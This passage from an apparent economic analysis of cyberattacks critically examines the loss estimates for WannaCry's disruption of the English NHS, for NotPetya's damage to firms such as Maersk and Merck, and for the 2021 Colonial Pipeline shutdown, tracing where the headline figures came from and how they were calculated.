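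Staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals could not send scans from one department to another, and laboratories had trouble testing blood and tissue samples. Officials found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the total, but trusts had disconnected many more to protect them. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere, and two were still doing so the following Tuesday. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, closed the incident after a week. According to the health department, restoring data and systems took until June or July.

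NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, excluding follow-up outpatient visits. It estimated a total of about 19,500 from the normal ratio of follow-up to first visits. At least 139 of the cancellations were urgent referrals for suspected cancer. Nobody recorded how many appointments family doctors cancelled or how many ambulances had to travel further.

The NHS was badly prepared. Its technology agency, NHS Digital, had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, but had no way to check whether they did. None of the 88 trusts whose security it inspected before the attack had passed. The timing helped, because family doctors' practices tend to close at weekends and had two days to recover.

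### What the disruption cost

The auditors could not give a cost because the health service had not calculated one. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) later estimated £92 million, made up of £19 million for lost patient care and £73 million for computer support. The department stressed that nobody had collected the data systematically. For lost care, it assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 per cent of NHS work for one week. For support during the attack, it assumed that each of the 80 trusts needed five days of a specialist's time, which came to £0.5 million. The remaining £72 million, more than three quarters of the total, is the estimated cost of recovery work, based on each organisation's size and how badly it was hit. A few trusts had reported their costs, but too few to test the estimate.

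*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) measured lost care instead of assuming it. The study used national records of hospital admissions, outpatient appointments and emergency visits from April to June 2017, and compared the change in activity at infected trusts with the change at uninfected ones for the week beginning 12 May. This separates the worm's effect from anything that affected all hospitals that week, such as the weather.

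Infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients than expected, with planned admissions down 9 per cent and emergency admissions down 4 per cent. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments. At the standard rates the NHS pays, the missing visits and admissions were worth £5.9 million (95 per cent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). If the worm had infected every trust to the same degree, the figure would have been £35 million.

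Even £5.9 million may overstate the value of the care that patients permanently lost. When an infected hospital sent an ambulance to an uninfected one, the difference in activity between them grew, although the patient still received treatment. Hospitals also rebooked many of the cancelled appointments, and the study does not subtract these. The study found no significant fall in total activity across all trusts that week.

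But the study covers only hospital activity. It omits family doctors and the cost of repairs, which may have been much larger than the cost of lost activity. Barts Health, one of the biggest trusts and one of the five that turned emergency patients away, put its cost at £4.8 million, including lost income and outside experts. That is hard to reconcile with £5.9 million for all the infected trusts unless repairs made up much of Barts's bill.

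Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, and trusts reported no harm to patients. The finding on deaths is weak evidence of safety. The average trust recorded only about 0.3 such deaths a day, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so the study could have missed a rise of up to a third. It also did not cover deaths on the wards or patients who became sicker while waiting for a new appointment. The researchers call mortality a crude measure of harm and point out that staff whose computers were down could not have filed the usual safety reports.

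### Where the $4 billion and $8 billion came from

Both of the best-known worldwide totals come from Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers. Within days of the attack, it estimated the cost at $4 billion. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) described this as "potential costs" and added that other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. PYMNTS's *Everything You Need To Know About WannaCry* called it the cost of business interruption. By September, the security company Trend Micro was citing it as an estimate of losses already incurred, according to Reinsurance News' *Total WannaCry losses pegged at $4 billion* (2017).

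The $8 billion figure came from Cyence, though people often credit it to *Harvard Business Review*. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, for instance, cites an article that the magazine published in 2019. The figure was already two years old by then. *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss* (Gallin, 2017) reported on 23 May 2017, eleven days after the attack, that the rating agency A.M. Best had attributed it to Cyence. It appeared again in July in Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017), an article about a study by Cyence and Lloyd's. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's research arm, had also printed it by December, as Risk & Insurance's *On Cyber, Businesses Still a Step Behind* (2017) shows. The two totals are therefore successive estimates by one firm, and the later one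 did not benefit from two years of hindsight.

Little is known about how Cyence reached either number. Tech Wire Asia's *Real winners of the WannaCry ransomware attack?* (2017), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the firm based the $8 billion figure on how often companies back up their systems and their type of business, and assumed that a company needed one to 12 hours to resume work. The article doesn't give the number of companies or the value of an hour's work at each, which largely determine the total. English hospitals needed days to resume work, so the assumed interruption was, if anything, short. The large total must therefore come from a very high number of companies or a very high value per hour.

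| Estimate | Made by | Published |
|---|---|---|
| About $0.5 billion | Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and RMS | 2018 |
| Over $1 billion in the first four days | KnowBe4, a seller of security training | May 2017 |
| $4 billion | Cyence | May 2017 |
| $8 billion | Cyence | May 2017 |

*Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports the KnowBe4 figure, which is based on the remark that large organisations had suffered massive downtime. The Cambridge estimate includes direct costs and indirect disruption, but neither figure comes with a calculation.

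### Checking the totals against the health service

The £92 million estimate for the NHS was worth about $120 million at the time. A worldwide loss of $8 billion would be about 67 times that amount, and a loss of $4 billion about 33 times. The NHS in England employs more than a million people and was among the worst-hit organisations anywhere. Other large victims included FedEx, Renault-Nissan and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, but the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies counted only several dozen large companies with losses and found that the worm mostly hit individuals, public bodies and smaller firms. The £5.9 million in lost hospital activity is the only part of the loss that anyone has measured from records, and it is about a thousandth of $8 billion.

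The cost per machine is another reason to doubt the figures. Spread over 300,000 computers, $8 billion is about $27,000 each, for an interruption that Cyence thought would last half a day at most. A few machines could have cost far more, since one locked computer can stop a whole production line, but $27,000 seems too high for an average. If Neino was right that the worm reached one to two million machines, the average falls to between $4,000 and $8,000, which is easier to believe.

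The Cambridge figure may be too low. It implies that the English health service suffered about a quarter of the world's losses, although the worm reached some 150 countries. The same publication put the cost of NotPetya at $2.5 billion to $3 billion, less than a third of the usual estimate of $10 billion. If it underestimated WannaCry by as much, the true loss was nearly $2 billion. For WannaCry, $0.5 billion to $2 billion is a reasonable calibration range, and $8 billion is better treated as an early guess that later writers copied.

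## NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, another malicious program began destroying data on computers in Ukraine and soon spread to companies in more than 60 other countries. It looked like Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, but worked differently, so the security firm Kaspersky called it NotPetya. Forecasters usually put its cost at $10 billion. The nine companies with the best-known losses together reported about $2.4 billion, and the evidence for the rest is much weaker.

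### How it spread

Many Ukrainian businesses file their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) describes how the attackers broke into the servers that distribute M.E.Doc's updates and used them to deliver NotPetya. The first victims installed the malware themselves, as part of a routine update from a supplier they trusted.

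Once inside a company, NotPetya used EternalBlue, the leaked tool behind WannaCry, to enter machines that lacked Microsoft's patch. Millions of machines were still unpatched after WannaCry, according to a case study by Columbia SIPA (2022). NotPetya also searched the memory of each infected machine for administrators' passwords and used them to log in to other machines. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve study of the attack's economic effects, points out that stolen passwords let it spread from unpatched computers to patched ones. A company could therefore lose all its machines even if it had patched nearly every one.

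WannaCry had searched the whole internet for vulnerable computers, whereas NotPetya's makers designed it to spread only through internal networks. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, suggests they probably did this to keep the attack targeted. But many multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the same network as their factories, warehouses and ports elsewhere. The advertising group WPP had never fully integrated its systems, and it lost only about $15 million.

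### A wiper that looked like ransomware

NotPetya demanded $300 in bitcoin, as WannaCry had, but in practice it was a wiper, malware that destroys data. Paying was useless. According to *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018), NotPetya encrypted parts of the hard disk that it had no way to restore, and the attackers had not arranged to keep track of the decryption codes.

The attackers gave every victim the same bitcoin address and had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July. Minárik argues that the ransom was probably a cover, because the payment system was much cruder than the rest of the operation. The small sum is weak evidence on its own, since WannaCry also earned almost nothing. The lack of any way to decrypt the files is better evidence, because victims soon stop paying criminals who never return data.

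### Who did it, and to whom

Ukraine blamed Russia, and the American and British governments did the same in February 2018. Russia denies responsibility. Many analysts attribute the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group they link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Nussbaum, reviewing the journalist Andy Greenberg's book about the group, traces its activity back to at least 2014, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 that left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over the grid attacks and NotPetya.

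There is good evidence that Ukraine was the target. The attackers chose to spread NotPetya through a program that few people outside the country had reason to use, and about 80 per cent of the affected systems were there. The victims included ministries, banks and metro systems, and radiation monitoring at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline.

The attack also hit Russian companies, including Rosneft, the country's largest oil company, and the bank Sberbank. Johansmeyer, in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, guesses that it cost Russia $245 million. He assumes that the two companies lost a fifth as much, relative to revenue, as the worst-hit Western firms, and concedes that any such fraction is arbitrary. The GRU had no obvious reason to attack Rosneft, so the attackers evidently could not control where NotPetya spread.

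### Maersk

Maersk, a Danish company, moves about a fifth of the world's freight. NotPetya reached it through its Ukrainian subsidiary and spread to offices and ports around the world. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, telephones and gate system shut down, and staff had to use paper documents.

The most serious loss was Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that hold the directory of users and machines and control who can log in. The company had about 150 of them and no backups, according to The Cipher Brief. One copy survived at an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline shortly before the attack. Maersk had to fly the equipment out to rebuild the rest.

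Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, but this was only a partial restoration. Customers faced delays for weeks, and Greenberg reported in *Wired* that some employees worked for nearly two months to rebuild the company's software.

Maersk's business was disrupted much less than its computers. Volume fell by only 20 per cent because employees handled the rest manually. The company put its loss at about $300 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue for the year. In the loss formula, d was at least ten days, but s only about a fifth.

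The reported figure is consistent with this. Maersk took in about $85 million a day, so losing a fifth of its revenue for ten days would have cost about $170 million. The remaining $130 million of the reported figure would cover repairs, extra expenses and the slower weeks that followed. If all its work had stopped for ten days, Maersk would have lost about $850 million in revenue. Without the surviving server in Ghana, the interruption would probably have lasted longer.

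### Merck and the other large victims

The American drug company Merck took longer to recover. NotPetya disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales, and the company could not fill orders for some products. It had to borrow doses of its HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Merck's reported losses grew as the disruption continued. By late October it had counted $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. The $310 million in CISA's table of large incidents is the sum of these two figures. Merck expected to lose a similar amount in the last quarter, and its total for 2017 was about $670 million. Greenberg later reported $870 million.

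Insurers refused some NotPetya claims, arguing that the attack was an act of war, according to Smarter MSP. Merck sued over $1.4 billion of property cover. New Jersey courts ruled in Merck's favour, and the company settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024.

Greenberg's list of six victims is the usual source of figures on company losses, and the EastWest Institute reprinted it in *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*. Crosignani and colleagues compiled their own list from company filings and newspaper reports.

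| Company | Business | *Wired*'s list | Crosignani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million | $670 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $400 million | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million | – |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Snacks | $188 million | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million | $117 million |
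| Nuance | Medical transcription | – | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | – | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | – | $15 million |
| Total | | $2.27 billion | $1.82 billion |

These figures mix different kinds of loss. Mondelez spent $84 million of its $180 million on investigating the attack and restoring its networks. Beiersdorf's $43 million may include hardly any lost output. The company said that €35 million of sales (about $40 million) had been delayed from the second quarter to the third. If the $43 million is that amount in dollars, it counts sales that the company later made.

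Estimates of FedEx's loss vary. NotPetya hit TNT Express, FedEx's European subsidiary, which was still using manual processes six weeks later and had affected systems until September. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million and later $400 million. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 paper from Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, puts the loss at about $1 billion but gives no breakdown.

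### Where the $10 billion came from

Greenberg also popularized the $10 billion figure. He reported in 2018 that a White House assessment had put the damage above that amount, and that a former official had confirmed this. The White House published no method, so it is unclear whether the assessment covered only the companies whose computers failed or also their customers. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, attributes the assessment to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre instead. The survey also treats NotPetya as the "empirical upper bound" on the damage from one compromised supplier, which is true only of past attacks.

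The six companies on Greenberg's list account for $2.3 billion. Adding Nuance, Beiersdorf and WPP brings the total to $2.4 billion.

Ukraine's own losses, usually put at $560 million, or 0.5 per cent of the country's output, add surprisingly little to the total. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces that figure to a remark by Oleksandr Danyliuk, then finance minister, who offered 0.5 per cent as his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer could not find the original article or any method behind the figure, and thinks the true loss may have been as low as $200 million.

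If Ukraine had 80 per cent of the affected systems but only $560 million of a $10 billion loss, the average loss per affected system was 67 times as high elsewhere as in Ukraine. Ukraine's much lower wages and output, and the very large companies among the foreign victims, would explain some of the difference. But a factor of 67 suggests that the Ukrainian figure is too low, the world total is too high, or both.

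In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Johansmeyer traces $4.9 billion of the $10 billion, using higher figures than the companies did. He counts $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data; $1 billion for FedEx; and $1.3 billion for a group that includes Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser and Nuance. With the companies' own figures, the total for the nine companies and Ukraine is $3 billion.

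Insurance data give some support to the higher figures. Verisk estimated the insured loss at over $3 billion, against $50 million to $60 million for WannaCry. Two losses made up more than 80 per cent of the NotPetya total, and most of it fell under ordinary property policies not written for cyberattacks. Insurers normally cover only part of a loss, yet Verisk's estimate exceeds everything the nine companies reported. Either the companies' accounts understate the damage, or Verisk included claims that insurers had not agreed to pay, such as Merck's. Johansmeyer helped to run the Verisk unit that made the estimate, so it is not independent of his own tally.

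That leaves $5 billion to $7 billion in losses not traced to any known victim. Some of these must have fallen on organisations that never published a loss, such as private firms, hospitals and government agencies. Johansmeyer assumes that these unpublished losses were minimal, because large listed companies would have had to disclose anything material. This is too confident, since CISA cited accounting thresholds of 2 to 10 per cent of revenue. A company with Maersk's revenue could have lost $600 million without reaching even the lower threshold.

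Even so, undisclosed losses are unlikely to fill the whole gap. Filling a $7 billion gap would take about 23 more victims with losses the size of Maersk's, and it is hard to believe that so many escaped notice. It would take more than 450 with losses the size of WPP's, which is easier to imagine, but nobody has documented them. The other possibility is that much of the $10 billion is downstream loss.

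### Losses among the victims' customers

Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure this downstream loss. They used a database of almost a million business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight victims in their column of the table. They then compared these companies' profits before and after the attack with those of unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country.

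In their example, two American firms make medical equipment. One ships its goods with Maersk, which has a subsidiary in Ukraine, and the other uses a shipping line without one. If the two firms' profits moved together until 2017 and the Maersk customer's then fell behind, NotPetya is the likely reason. The comparison is fairly convincing because a firm's own security, which could affect whether NotPetya infected the firm itself, would have had little effect on whether it infected the firm's shipping line.

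The victims' customers saw their profits fall by an amount equal to 1.3 per cent of their assets in 2017 and 2018, or about a quarter of a typical company's profit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. Customers with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry had no measurable loss, while those with one to four saw profits fall by 2.9 per cent of assets. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

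The study is best known for its claim that the eight victims' customers lost four times as much as the victims themselves, $7.3 billion compared with $1.8 billion. The total is $9.1 billion, close to the White House figure. But the $7.3 billion estimate is much less reliable than the finding that customers lost money.

Crosignani and colleagues calculated the $7.3 billion figure from the 1.3 per cent estimate and the average assets and profit rates of customers in four size groups. Their published averages imply that the customers earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3 per cent of that is $7.3 billion. However, the 1.3 per cent is a share of the customers' assets, which totalled about $9 trillion. Taken literally, the estimate implies a loss of nearly $120 billion a year.

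The $120 billion figure is not credible either. The statistical method gives every company equal weight, but the largest quarter of the customers owned four fifths of the assets. If the attack hurt small customers badly and large ones hardly at all, the average could be right while the $120 billion was still far too high. The fourfold figure depends on the $7.3 billion, which the paper calls conservative but which appears to rest on a confusion between profits and assets.

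The comparison may also overstate the loss to the economy, because competitors may have made some of the sales that the affected customers lost. If those competitors are in the comparison group, their gains widen the measured gap between the two groups.

### A model with a range of $3 billion to $57 billion

*Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) instead models how a loss at one company spreads through the economy. It uses input-output analysis, which relies on a table of how much each industry buys from every other. The modeller cuts the attacked company's output and calculates how much less other industries can sell or produce. The estimated loss from NotPetya ranges from $3 billion to $57 billion.

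This type of model is very sensitive to its starting assumptions. The estimated loss is proportional to the output that the first victims lose, so doubling the length of the interruption doubles the estimate. The estimate also depends on how easily companies can replace a missing supplier. Standard input-output analysis assumes that they cannot, and that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A long outage with no substitutes can therefore cost many times as much as a short one that customers can work around.

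*Systemic cyber risks* (Welburn, 2020), a talk on a related model of links between firms, describes following a loss up to a company's suppliers and their suppliers, and down to its customers and their customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that losses spread only to the victims' direct customers, and only where those customers had few alternatives. This is a good reason to doubt the top of the range, but not the bottom.

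Johansmeyer rejects both ends of the range, $3 billion and $57 billion, as "severe outliers" from a source with a "fluid methodology", and says the range is too wide to be useful. That leaves him with three estimates, all between $8 billion and $10 billion, of which he considers the White House figure the most credible. But the $8 billion estimate comes from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop in 2023, so the agreement between the three is weak evidence. A wide range may also accurately reflect how little anyone knows.

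The $3 billion estimate matches the losses that the nine companies and Ukraine reported, and other early estimates were as low or lower. In the summer of 2017, Cyence put NotPetya's cost at $850 million, according to The Express Tribune. The same firm had put WannaCry's at $8 billion, more than nine times as much. By the end of the year, the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in reported NotPetya losses, and the count was still rising, according to CFR.

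| Estimate | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 billion | Cyence, 2017 | Economic cost, estimated within weeks |
| $1.2 billion | Cybereason, 2017 | Losses that companies had reported so far |
| $2.5 billion to $3 billion | Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2018 | Worldwide cost |
| $4.9 billion | Johansmeyer | Losses traced to Ukraine and named companies |
| $9.1 billion | Crosignani and colleagues | Eight victims and their customers |
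| $10 billion | White House assessment | Not stated |
| $3 billion to $57 billion | Welburn and Strong | Modelled losses across the economy |

NotPetya probably caused between $3 billion and $5 billion in direct losses. The full economic loss may have reached $10 billion, but that figure is a useful comparison only for scenarios that also count losses among customers and suppliers. Scenarios that count only the organisations whose own systems fail should be compared with the lower range. A predicted direct loss of $300 billion would be 60 to 100 times NotPetya's direct loss, rather than the 30 times obtained from the $10 billion figure.

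### How companies absorbed the losses

NotPetya showed that one group of attackers could destroy data at large companies on several continents, including companies it had no apparent reason to attack. Yet most of the victims were working again within weeks, and the slowest within months, partly because the malware left their hardware usable.

The victims' customers got through the disruption by borrowing. Crosignani and colleagues examined confidential loan records from 37 large American banks, which included 85 of these customers. Many companies have credit lines, which are loans agreed in advance that they can draw on when they need cash. The affected customers drew 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more of their available credit than similar companies did. Banks judged them riskier and charged them slightly more interest, but the customers were no more likely to miss payments and did not cut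 jobs or investment.

Affected customers also changed suppliers. In the six months after the attack, they formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships with companies in the victim's industry than similar firms did. In 2018 they became more likely to drop the supplier that had been attacked. Some victims therefore continued to lose business after their computers were working again, though their competitors gained much of it.

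Johansmeyer sees NotPetya as another sign that economies can absorb cyber losses. He cites a proposal by three insurance scholars to treat a cyber loss as significant for a country only if it reaches 0.2 to 2 per cent of national output. NotPetya may have passed the lower threshold in Ukraine, but it did not do so in any other country.

He is right about the size of the loss, but the recovery owed a lot to favourable conditions. The economy was growing, and banks were willing to lend. Most of the big victims had rivals that were still operating, so many customers could buy elsewhere. An attack that stopped every large shipping line at once would have left Maersk's customers with far fewer alternatives.

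## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline's customers had fewer alternatives than Maersk's. The company runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, from Houston to the New York area. In May 2021, ransomware hit its business computers, and employees shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The attackers never controlled it. The pipeline stayed shut for about five and a half days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of gasoline. Drivers rushing to fill their tanks caused much of the shortage.

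### From the ransom note to the restart

DarkSide, a criminal group with links to Russia, got into Colonial's network through an old remote-access account that the company had not meant to leave in use. Only a password protected the account. The group copied about 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked files on the business network.

Colonial's chief executive described the morning of Friday 7 May to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). An employee found the ransom note just before 5 am. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, staff began closing the line at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut down. The whole system had previously been down only for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

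Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. The decryption tool only partly worked. A month later the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), the record of a hearing on the attack. That was 85 per cent of the coins, but bitcoin's price had fallen, so they were worth only $2.3 million, about half of what Colonial had paid.

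Some small branch lines were running again by 9 May. The main lines restarted on the evening of 12 May, and Colonial reported normal operations on 15 May, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021). In the second week of June, the company was still restoring seven finance systems that it had lost on the first morning.

### Why Colonial stopped a working pipeline

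When the supervisor ordered the shutdown, nobody at the company knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. The ransom note was on the business network, but the malware might have reached, or been about to reach, the separate network that controls the pipeline. Blount told senators that even a 1 per cent chance of this justified a shutdown. This makes sense if the worst outcome is bad enough, and an attacker who could change the pressure in a fuel pipeline might do serious physical damage.

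Colonial also could not rule out a physical attack, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. They found no damage. By June, Mandiant, the security firm Colonial hired, had found no evidence that DarkSide entered the control network.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Colonial could have kept pumping if it had been able to verify that the two networks were properly separated. That would have helped, but it may not have been enough. The attack hit a billing and customer communication system, according to EPRINC's *The Colonial Hack Report* (2021), and Blount said the company had to repair critical business systems before it could restart. Colonial doesn't own the fuel it carries for more than 250 shippers to about 260 delivery points, and it would be hard to keep delivering for long without knowing who owned which fuel.

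Employees operated some sections manually, reading pressure gauges in the field, but the operations team judged that repairing the computers would be faster than running the whole system by hand. Many of the people who knew how to run the pipeline without computers had retired.

Precautionary shutdowns also added to the disruption from WannaCry, when some English hospital trusts turned off systems that the worm had not infected. In both cases the damage depended partly on how little the defenders knew, because operators may shut down machinery that an attacker can't reach if they can't tell whether it is safe.

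### How much fuel, and how many empty stations

Colonial carries about 2.5 million barrels of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day, roughly 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The Southeast depends on it most because no refineries between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic make much transport fuel, according to EIA's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). CISA's *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021), written on the fourth day of the shutdown, put Colonial's share at more than 70 per cent in Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee and Virginia. A smaller pipeline along part of the same route was already at or near capacity.

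GasBuddy, an app that tracks fuel prices and outages, published the share of stations without gasoline. In the table, its figures for the morning of 12 May come from CNN, those for the days after the restart come from CNN's *More than 80% of gas stations in DC are out of gas* and Best Life, and those for 17 May come from WTAM (2021).

| Place | 12 May, before the restart | Days after the restart | 17 May |
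|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | – | 81% | 67% |
| North Carolina | 24.8% | 58% | 52% |
| South Carolina | 13.4% | 48% | 47% |
| Georgia | 15.4% | – | – |
| Virginia | 15.0% | – | – |
| Florida | 4.2% | 24% | – |
| Maryland | 3.5% | – | – |
| Tennessee | 2.8% | – | – |

The share of North Carolina gas stations without fuel peaked above 70 per cent and was still 47 per cent on 18 May, six days after the pipeline restarted, according to ABC11's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021). At the Senate hearing, one senator said nearly 16,000 stations had run out of fuel.

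Air travel suffered less. One major airline altered its routes (Gittleson, 2021, *Energy secretary*), and jet fuel shortages at regional airports diverted some flights. Colonial directly supplies seven airports, including Atlanta, Charlotte and Washington Dulles, and airports usually store enough fuel for three to five days. The shutdown also came at a fairly good time for airlines, because the pandemic was still keeping many people from flying.

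### Lost supply and panic buying

The shutdown held back nearly 14 million barrels of fuel, minus whatever moved through manually operated lines. Gasoline made up 8 or 9 million barrels of this, if its share was the same as in all fuel the East Coast receives from the Gulf. The region's storage tanks could cover the shortfall for a while. East Coast gasoline stocks fell only 7 per cent, from 64.6 million barrels on 30 April to about 60 million on 14 May, according to weekly figures from S&P Global. Stations were running out of gasoline while the region still had plenty. Jennifer Granholm, then energy secretary, said on 11 May that the country had enough gasoline but had to get it to the right places.

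Meanwhile, East Coast gasoline demand on Monday 10 May was up 32.5 per cent, according to Axios' *Gas prices rise in several states as pipeline outage crimps supply*. Tom Kloza of the Oil Price Information Service told the Associated Press that many of the stations in trouble were selling three or four times their normal daily amount (carried by Fortune, 2021). At that rate, a tank that usually lasts four days would be empty in little more than one, and tanker trucks could not refill thousands of stations at once.

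S&P Global (2021) estimated that drivers hoarded about 5 million barrels of fuel. But it put actual demand for the week at 9.22 million barrels a day and underlying demand at 8.86 million, a difference of only 2.5 million barrels over seven days. The other half may have come from stations' tanks, since the official demand data count fuel when it leaves terminals and refineries. Either way, most of the hoarding was probably drivers topping up. If 30 million drivers with 15-gallon tanks go from half full to nine tenths full, they take 4.3 million barrels.

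The pattern of empty stations also suggests that panic mattered more than lost supply at first. Nashville had no other source of fuel because a closed lock had cut off most barges, yet on the morning of 12 May fewer than 3 per cent of Tennessee's stations were out of fuel, compared with a quarter in North Carolina. Both states got more than 70 per cent of their fuel from Colonial, so dependence on the pipeline can't explain the difference, though Tennessee may have had fuller tanks beforehand. Best Life counts Florida among the places that suffered only because of shortages nearby, and even there almost a quarter of stations were out of fuel on 15 May.

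Some of the delay after the restart was travel time. Fuel moves through the pipe at about five miles an hour, and gasoline stored in Houston takes about two weeks to reach East Coast filling stations, according to Financial Advisor. But Colonial had kept the line full and under pressure, so deliveries along the route did not have to wait for fuel from Houston. *Communicating Scarcity* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, finds that hoarding prolonged the shortages after service resumed. It also rejects the idea that the buyers were simply irrational. A driver who sees queues on the news has good reason to fill up today, even if everybody would be better off waiting.

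### What the shutdown did to prices

Gasoline prices were already rising before the shutdown as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The average American price passed $3 a gallon in May 2021 for the first time since 2014, and many people blamed the attack. The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria tried to separate the two causes in *The Effect of the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown on Gasoline Prices* (*Economics Letters*, 2021). They found that the shutdown raised the average price in affected areas by only 4 cents a gallon, according to the University of Kansas's *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021).

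Tsvetanov and Slaria used daily prices of regular gasoline in individual cities. They compared the change in affected cities with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. The studies of English hospitals after WannaCry and of the NotPetya victims' customers used the same method.

Surprisingly, prices barely reacted until the very end of the six-day shutdown. Most of the increase came after the pipeline had reopened, and Tsvetanov describes the effect as "delayed and persistent".

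A leak in 2016 had a much larger effect on prices. It shut Colonial's gasoline line for six to twelve days, depending on the account, and prices in Georgia rose by more than 30 cents a gallon, according to Hart Energy. That is a simple before-and-after change in one heavily dependent state, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 4-cent average over a wider area. But wholesale prices also reacted less in 2021, which Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* attributes partly to a global oversupply of fuel.

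The disruption may have been serious even though its effect on prices was small. Hofmann and Reinmuth (2025) explain in *Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline*, a study of a two-week episode in Britain, that when prices adjust slowly, queues and empty pumps determine who gets fuel. Price indexes don't record the hour a driver might spend looking for an open station.

Much of the extra money drivers paid was, like a ransom, a transfer, in this case to fuel sellers. The East Coast uses about 3.2 million barrels of gasoline a day, so an extra 4 cents a gallon would cost its drivers about $5 million a day if every state were affected.

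### No credible total

Nobody has published a credible estimate of the total economic loss. *Cyber security of OT networks* cites "industry estimates" of more than $25 million a day, which would come to about $140 million for the whole shutdown, but it doesn't say who made the estimates or whose losses they cover.

The losses can't have been mainly Colonial's, and nearly all the harm fell downstream, on those who depended on the fuel. The company paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than its net income that year, so its profit was below $2 million a day. Even if it lost three times that in income each day, five and a half days would have cost it about $30 million, plus the ransom and the repairs. For the loss formula, only one organisation's output stopped, and its daily output is worth little compared with the fuel it carries.

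The largest downstream cost was probably wasted time. If drivers hoarded the 5 million barrels 10 gallons at a time, they made 21 million extra visits to filling stations. If each visit took half an hour, and that time was worth $10, the total is about $210 million. Drivers who weren't hoarding also had to queue, and some people could not get to work, so the true cost could be several times higher. This estimate multiplies several guesses together, but it suggests a total in the hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a billion, which is well below NotPetya's.

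Some of the other losses were only delays. Refiners on the Gulf Coast could not ship their gasoline, and several cut production. Once the pipeline was running normally, Gulf stocks fell by 2.3 million barrels in a week as the stranded fuel moved north.

### Why a second week would have cost more

Stored fuel kept the cost of the shutdown down, but it would have run out if the shutdown had lasted long enough. The East Coast had about 20 days' worth of gasoline and more than a month's worth of diesel and similar fuels when the shutdown began, according to the IEA's *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies* (2021). Since Colonial supplies less than half of the region's fuel, 20 days of stocks could in theory replace its deliveries for more than 40 days.

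The US Energy Department expected trouble much sooner. CISA's assessment of 10 May cites the department's warning that a shutdown lasting beyond 12 May, five days after the pipeline stopped, would have "widespread impacts on fuel supply" in the Southeast and the central Atlantic states. The regional average hides local shortages, because fuel in New Jersey is little use to a driver in Raleigh, and terminals normally restock with gasoline every five or six days.

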